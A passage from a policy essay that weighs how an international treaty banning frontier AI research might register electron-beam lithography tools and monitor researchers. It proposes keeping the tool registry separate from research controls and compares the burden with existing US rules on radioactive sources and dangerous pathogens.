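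Article IX would then require each government to stay in touch with researchers in areas close to the restricted ones. The technical body could use interviews run by the United States and China, checks on researchers' employment, and auditors inside "projects difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". Article IX in *If Anyone Builds It* would also allow monitoring of researchers' whereabouts. The notes to the current draft discuss extending monitoring to people who design and make semiconductors.

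An official who had to find those people could start with the electron-beam registry, which would list the addresses of nearly all the laboratories that can draw features a few nanometres wide. The official could get names from the laboratories' booking logs, and would see a long run of transistor patterns as a reason for an interview. A cautious laboratory manager might turn away such users without being asked, much as contracting officials added restrictions that export law didn't require.

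*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes how governments could check compliance with a research ban but leaves open what the ban should cover. "High-risk" organisations would declare themselves and accept monitoring, and an organisation could count as high-risk simply because its legitimate work resembles restricted research. The 28 possible measures include registering research plans in advance, reviewing papers before publication and putting monitoring software on work computers. Scher concedes that it is hard to predict where research will lead, and warns that governments could use such measures for political repression and that even well-meaning officials could damage unrestricted research.

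Drafters could separate the tool registry from the research controls in the treaty text. The registry would hold no users' names or project titles, and the division that controls research would have no access to it. Owning or using a listed tool could not be grounds for an interview or an embedded auditor. Booking logs would stay at the laboratory unless inspectors had separate evidence about a particular machine, such as a false serial number or an unexplained move.

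One drawback of this separation is that the people looking for banned chip research might not learn that twelve research tools had moved into one building. The registry's own inspectors could still visit the building and pass on evidence of a violation without opening the whole list. A harder problem is that universities would report through their own governments. A national agency would hold a copy of the declarations, and the treaty body could not easily tell how the agency used it. The agency could also identify many of the same researchers from their papers, which usually name the fabrication method. Separation would stop the treaty body from treating a listed laboratory as a suspect, but it would not protect scientists from a government determined to watch them.

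### Registers that laboratories already keep

Supporters of a full list can fairly point out that laboratories already report hazardous materials. Since 2009, American owners of radioactive sources in the two most dangerous of five categories have reported to a national tracking system. They must record a source's manufacture, transfer, receipt or disposal by the end of the next working day, and check their inventory against the system once a year. An electron-beam tool is harmless to the people around it and moves much less often than many sources, so reporting it should be easier.

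Rules on dangerous pathogens require much more. An American laboratory that keeps anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus must register with the government and accept inspections. The FBI checks everyone who has access, officials must approve transfers in advance, and citizens of some countries cannot have access unless they are permanent residents.

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) measured how research changed after Congress tightened these rules in 2001 and 2002. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover. The numbers of papers and researchers grew, though many had feared they would fall. But the funding spent per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. Authors also entered and left anthrax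 and Ebola research faster than they did *Klebsiella* research.

The rules did not cause all of that increase. The government spent heavily on biodefence after the anthrax letters of 2001, and some of that money would have gone to new laboratories and slow projects under any rules. The pathogen system also combines a register with background checks, secure rooms and approval for transfers, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of a form that lists a machine's serial number. A declaration of electron-beam tools would be closer to the register of radioactive sources. If the treaty attached Article IX's interviews and auditors to the declaration, the pathogen rules would be the better guide.
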